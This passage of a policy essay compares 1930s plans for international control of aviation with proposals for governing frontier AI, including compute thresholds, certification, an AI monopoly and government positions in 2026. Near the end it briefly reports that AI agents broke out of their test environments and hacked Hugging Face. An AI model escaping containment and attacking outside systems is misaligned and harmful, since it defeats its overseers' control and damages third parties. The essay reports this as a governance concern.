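Some AI laws also use a numerical threshold, placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. Unlike the Allied rules, neither law forbids developers from exceeding the threshold.

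Any comparison between these thresholds and the aircraft limits is an inference. A limit on unladen weight resembles a threshold on training compute, since both measure what goes into the machine. The Nine Rules limited speed, ceiling and load, which describe what an aircraft can do, so they were closer to a test of an AI model's abilities.

Technical progress can make an input limit too loose, as Baldwin warned about aircraft and Belfield concedes about compute. Both AI laws make some allowance for this. The European Commission can change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can designate models that fall below it. California counts the compute developers use to modify a model after its first training run. Neither threshold counts the compute a finished model uses when it answers, although letting a model work longer on a problem can improve the result.

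Progress can also make a limit too strict, as happened in the 1920s. Airlines needed aircraft that could fly faster and carry more, so ordinary airliners exceeded the limits within a few years. A fixed compute threshold will likewise cover more and more ordinary models as training runs grow.

Testing AI models' abilities directly would identify capable models however little compute they had used, but it would not solve the problem of separating civil from military technology. The Nine Rules measured aircraft performance but still failed to separate airliners from bombers, because passengers and air forces valued the same qualities. An AI test would face the same difficulty with any ability useful to both civil and military users, such as finding flaws in software.

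### International standards for civil use

Aviation eventually took a narrower approach, which was to make civil use safe and leave military use alone. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which dates from 1944, sets standards for aircraft, crews and airports, and audits how well governments enforce them. Its founding convention covers only civil aircraft.

Common standards met a real need. In the League of Nations volume of 1930, law professor Hans Oppikofer noted that one country could certify an aircraft as airworthy while another rejected it. He also warned that governments could use safety tests to shut out foreign manufacturers.

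*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, modeled partly on ICAO. An International AI Organization would certify that states, rather than individual companies, meet international standards of oversight. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialized AI hardware to those countries. Governments would therefore have a commercial reason to regulate their developers, and the international body would not need to inspect every company.

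Trager is also a co-author of a strong objection to relying on standards. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that national standards can work for the way people use AI, but become less viable when developers are racing and each gains by cutting corners. They think only four arrangements could govern states' military sectors:

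- a non-proliferation regime with rules on use;
- intrusive monitoring of AI development in every country;
- an international monopoly;
- the dominance of one leading power.

Standards for civil use are not among them. They also find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

By 1930 most countries certified and registered their civil aircraft, yet military spending kept rising. Groves cites figures given in the House of Commons in 1929 showing that spending on air armaments since 1925 had grown by 28% in Italy, 92% in France and 126% in the United States, but had fallen by 10% in Britain.

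Certification could still reduce accidents and criminal misuse, and the export controls might slow military work in countries that did not join. But certification would do little to slow an arms race between two certified great powers.

### Copies, chips and data centers

Aircraft can be seen and counted, and a country that sells one no longer has it. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a computer file, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, share and steal. Scrapping the Staaken airliner removed it for good, but an inspector who watches a developer delete a model cannot be sure that no other copy exists.

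Inspection can also destroy the value of the weapons it examines. A cyber weapon works largely because its target does not know about it, whereas explosives are just as powerful after they have been counted. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal", which gives states another reason to refuse inspectors.

Converting an AI model to military use may require no physical change. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the system predicted to be far more toxic. Guest, by contrast, had allowed a week for turning an airliner into a bomber, because mechanics would have had to fit bomb racks. Groves could also dismiss most light aircraft as useless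 for bombing. General-purpose models are harder to sort this way, because a hospital and an army can use the same one.

The main reply is that making and running advanced models takes physical hardware. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the supply chain for computing power has several chokepoints, and Belfield's argument for regulating compute relies on the same concentration of supply. Aviation had a rough equivalent in aircraft engines. The 1922 rules limited Germany's stocks of engines to what its civil aircraft strictly needed, and the 1926 agreement required Germany to list every engine.

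Hardware controls work best before a model exists, because training a leading model takes far more computing power in one place than running a single copy of it. Someone who has copied the weights may need many fewer chips to use them. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, but they cannot learn from the count whether the work is civil or military.

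## Sovereignty and the consent of the great powers

The plans to internationalize aviation conflicted with the rule that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. Governments had only recently written this rule down, in the Paris Convention of October 1919, the first general treaty on flying. Members let one another's civil aircraft fly over their territory in peacetime, but military aircraft needed special permission, and in wartime each government regained its freedom of action. A 1929 amendment made clear that a state could also refuse regular services by a foreign airline.

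The convention set up an international commission that could change technical rules, such as those on markings, lights and logbooks, by a three-quarters vote. Governments were willing to share this power as long as each still decided who could fly over its territory. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and Germany and the Soviet Union never joined.

Internationalization would have taken far more from states: their large aircraft, command of their bombers, and much of an industry that European governments subsidized. Holman describes the international air force as a pooling of sovereignty that some people welcomed, and others feared, as the start of a European or world state. Giving up command was especially risky because a government under attack would have had to wait for a decision in Geneva.

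### The negotiations at Geneva

France wanted security against Germany before disarming. Britain and the United States had promised in 1919 to defend France, but the promise lapsed when the US Senate did not approve the American treaty. Britain then rejected two schemes to strengthen the League, the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 and the Geneva Protocol of 1924. According to Holman, interest in an international air force grew after these failures. French ministers saw a League air force as another way to commit Britain in advance, so the French plans of 1932 were partly a request for an alliance.

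Germany demanded equal treatment, since the Treaty of Versailles had presented German disarmament as a first step towards disarmament by everyone. Its delegates argued that the other powers should either disarm to Germany's level or let it rearm. They proposed abolishing all air forces, which Germany officially did not have. They had less reason to give up Germany's large airlines. Germany stayed away from the Conference in the autumn of 1932 and returned after Britain, France, Italy and the United States conceded in December that it should have equal rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations". That wording left open whether equality or security had to come first.

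Britain called for international control of aviation but attached reservations. According to *Regulation of Aviation* (Taranaki Daily News, 1933), Anthony Eden told the Conference on 16 February 1933 that unregulated air development would end in tragedy, and that states could abolish air forces only if they also accepted international control of civil aviation. A month later the British government presented a draft convention that banned bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions", meaning the empire. The draft left a permanent commission to work out how to abolish military aircraft, but made abolition conditional on finding an effective way to supervise civil ones. Other countries had little reason to scrap their bombers while Britain kept some for Iraq and the Indian frontier.

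The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, objected at the same February meeting. The Taranaki Daily News reports his argument that his country's geographical position made the proposed control "neither feasible nor desirable". In June 1932 President Hoover had proposed abolishing all bombers, so the United States was not against air disarmament as such. But most American airlines flew between American cities, and an ocean separated those cities from any power whose airliners could have bombed them. Control would have put a large domestic industry under foreign supervision to protect the country from a danger it hardly faced. The United States was also outside the League, which would have run the scheme.

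The meeting appointed a committee of eighteen to draw up questions, and by the end of March the air talks had stopped. Japan announced that month that it was leaving the League, which had condemned its occupation of Manchuria. In October 1933 Britain presented a revised timetable under which Germany would accept several years of supervision before the other powers disarmed. Germany left the Conference that day and gave notice that it would leave the League. In April 1934 France refused to negotiate further over German rearmament, and the Conference petered out by the end of the year.

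### Why the plans failed

The air talks had stalled seven months before Hitler walked out, so his walkout cannot explain why the plans failed. But he had been chancellor since January 1933, and the political collapse may already have been discouraging the negotiators.

Attachment to sovereignty does not explain much by itself either. France had one of the strongest air forces in Europe and still offered to put its heaviest bombers under the League. It was ready to trade some sovereignty for security, but nobody would accept its terms. Commercial interest motivated Baldwin's warning about hampering civil aviation and probably contributed to the American objection, but it cannot explain why states also kept their bombers.

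Mistrust probably did the most damage while the talks continued. France would not disarm without a guarantee, Germany would not accept inferior status until France felt safe, and Britain wanted proof that supervision would work before relying on it. Each position was reasonable given the other two. A League air force could have resolved the deadlock only if the powers had already trusted the League to command it.

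This reading is an inference from the order of the proposals. It fits Europe better than the United States, which did not fear attack by its neighbors. The events of 1944 are a partial test of it, because by then the Allies were winning the war and Germany had no say.

### Chicago and the United Nations Charter

The war revived the idea. Chesterman recounts that the American Society of International Law, at its 1944 meeting, discussed in detail an international air force that could serve as a "spearpoint for police action". In January of that year Australia and New Zealand had agreed to press for an international authority to run the world's main air routes. At the International Civil Aviation Conference, which opened in Chicago in November, they proposed that one international body own and operate the airlines on these routes, while each state kept its domestic services. This plan was narrower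 than the World Airways scheme, which covered every aircraft.

Both countries lay at the far end of long routes that richer countries' airlines would otherwise control. The United States, by contrast, had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft during the war and wanted its airlines to compete freely. Britain, which had concentrated on combat aircraft, wanted an international authority to share out flights and regulate fares, but it did not back common ownership. The Soviet Union did not take part.

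The delegates rejected the single airline. Article 1 of the convention they signed repeats the Paris formula of "complete and exclusive sovereignty", and Article 6 requires a state's permission for any scheduled international service into its territory. National airlines would fly under common technical rules, which the new ICAO would maintain. Governments then exchanged routes in separate treaties, beginning with an Anglo-American agreement in 1946. The convention still allows states to create joint airlines, so international ownership failed because governments did not choose it.

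The 1944 Chicago conference suggests that commercial interests and sovereignty could defeat plans to internationalize civil aviation even without a hostile Germany. But the comparison with 1932 is imperfect, because by 1944 purpose-built heavy bombers had weakened the main military argument for taking airlines away from states, which was that airliners could be converted into bombers. If the delegates had still feared airliners as they did in 1932, some might have accepted more international control.

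The military half of the plans ended in a compromise. Chesterman reports that the Soviet delegation raised the possibility of an international air force at Dumbarton Oaks, the 1944 talks that drafted the outline of the United Nations. The negotiators settled on national contingents instead. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members promise to make forces available to the Security Council through special agreements, which they were to negotiate "as soon as possible". The main argument for a standing air police had been that it could respond quickly to a knock-out blow, and Article 45 aims for the same speed by requiring members to keep national air force contingents "immediately available" for urgent joint action.

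The military chiefs of the five permanent members of the Security Council tried to work out the details but were deadlocked by 1948. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equal forces, whereas the others wanted contributions that differed in kind but were comparable overall. The United States also wanted a much larger force than the Soviet Union did. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. Even if states had done so, each permanent member could have vetoed action against itself, which the designers of the 1930s plans had tried to prevent.

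### Is there a precedent for great-power restraint?

Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that major powers have never clearly limited a powerful military technology without a ready substitute, and they examine the apparent exceptions to support this. States could agree to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons because those weapons endangered the side using them and nuclear weapons deterred better. The treaty also has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 limited the deployment of weapons that hardly anyone thought useful at the time. The United States accepted limits on missile defense in 1972, when the technology did not work well, and withdrew from the agreement once the technology looked more promising.

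They explain the pattern by arguing that a small country can give up a weapon because a great power promises to protect it, whereas a great power has no stronger protector.

The aviation record is consistent with the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues but adds little support for it. Governments in 1932 thought that nothing could replace the bomber, and the great powers kept it. But the negotiators never finished a treaty for the powers to accept or refuse, and several objections, such as Gibson's about geography, had little to do with substitutes. The case therefore cannot distinguish their explanation from mistrust, commercial interest or bad timing. It does show that the pattern they describe extends to a failed proposal, which their appendix omits because it lists only signed treaties.

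The French plan complicates the claim. France was a major power, but it behaved much like one of the small states, offering to hand over weapons if others guaranteed its safety. This suggests a reliable promise of protection might persuade some major powers to accept limits where no substitute weapon exists. Britain and the United States did not make that promise, so nobody knows whether France would have handed over its weapons.

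### The case for a monopoly, and the objections

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no precedent for verified limits, and they do not dismiss a bolder arrangement in which only one international body could build the most advanced AI. Under verified limits, states and companies would keep their computing power, and inspectors would have to determine whether each large training run was allowed. Under a monopoly, the international body would control the inputs, above all advanced chips, so that nobody else could build such a system. Inspectors would track hardware but would not need to look closely at what governments were doing with it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had reasoned similarly, concluding that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security".

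The interwar designs suggest that international ownership would reduce the need for inspection less than it appears to. The French plan put the heaviest bombers under the League's control, but it still needed inspectors to monitor the medium ones and check that "light" aircraft really were light. An AI monopoly would face the same problem, because better algorithms would allow smaller collections of chips to do more, and those would then need inspection too.

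They raise three further objections to a monopoly: a rival might cheat, a state or group of states might capture the organization and shut others out of its benefits, or the organization might seize power for itself. They expect poorer countries in particular to distrust it.

The air force planners had all three worries too. Noel Baker's plan placed bases in small countries so that no great power could seize the aircraft. Emery-Xu and colleagues want instead to protect members from the monopoly, and suggest putting its data centers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. They also discuss technical locks that would let a training run start only if several governments supplied their keys. The League had no comparable lock for aircraft, which needed only a pilot and some fuel to fly.

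A lock would make capture harder, but it would not stop a government from building its own system in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cooperation between states usually depends on the threat of later retaliation, and that a single violation with a powerful enough AI might leave nobody able to retaliate. Interwar governments had the same fear about a knock-out blow from the air. This gave them a reason to want a common air force, but also to keep their own for as long as they doubted the common one.

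### Private firms and concentrated computing power

The politics of AI differ from those of 1930s aviation in two ways. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments owned the bombers and many European airlines depended on state subsidies. Most of the computing power for AI is also in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the first condition could make control easier. A government may accept outside monitoring of its companies more readily than of its armed forces, because the monitor can assure other states that the companies are obeying the rules. They doubt the condition will last, since states are unlikely to leave a militarily decisive technology to companies.

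AI companies have moved further towards control than the airlines did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea without working out its details. In September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and that Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use. Neither request would give an international body ownership of the companies' models.

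The concentration of computing power reduces the number of governments that have to agree. Sixty-one states took part at Geneva, and even a plan for Europe alone needed the agreement of France, Germany, Britain and Italy. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's advanced AI. But the concentration also gives each country something close to a veto, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that it would be hard to offer a country with a large lead enough to persuade it to give that lead up. The United States could reject air control in 1933 because it was far from the danger, and it is in a stronger position to reject AI control, as the country with the most to lose from a limit.

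### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States opposes an international authority for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government "totally" rejected international bodies' attempts to take centralized control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and build partnerships among market economies, IANS reported in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

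Kratsios repeated the position on 23 September 2026, at the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The American position had not changed even though, two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

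China is more favorable to international institutions, at least in public. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) describes it as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. China has also started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). China's statements are weak evidence that it would admit inspectors to its own data centers, because China risks little by supporting oversight in general terms while American opposition makes an agreement unlikely.

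Other members of the Security Council divided in ways that partly recall Geneva. France, which convened the meeting, again asked for the most. Its foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and build a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the state news agency Xinhua. Britain's foreign secretary stressed that governments have a duty to make AI safe and AI companies transparent. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls.

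The United Nations has so far created forums for advice and discussion. In August 2025, as Stokel-Walker describes, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can inspect a developer or stop a training run. The Assembly could create them over a great power's objections because no state has a veto there, but it cannot compel states to admit inspectors. Secretary-General António Guterres, who once welcomed the idea of an agency like the IAEA, is leaving office.

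After a summit in September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a much smaller agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The channel may help prevent a misunderstanding, but it leaves every model and chip under national control.

Chesterman judged that there was "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. He cited the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024 and which did not mention an agency. His judgement still describes American policy, but it is now too strong for everyone else, since France wants a global mechanism and the head of a leading AI company has asked for verification. An inspection body would, however, need access to American companies and data centers, and the US government has ruled out the kind of authority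 that could demand it.
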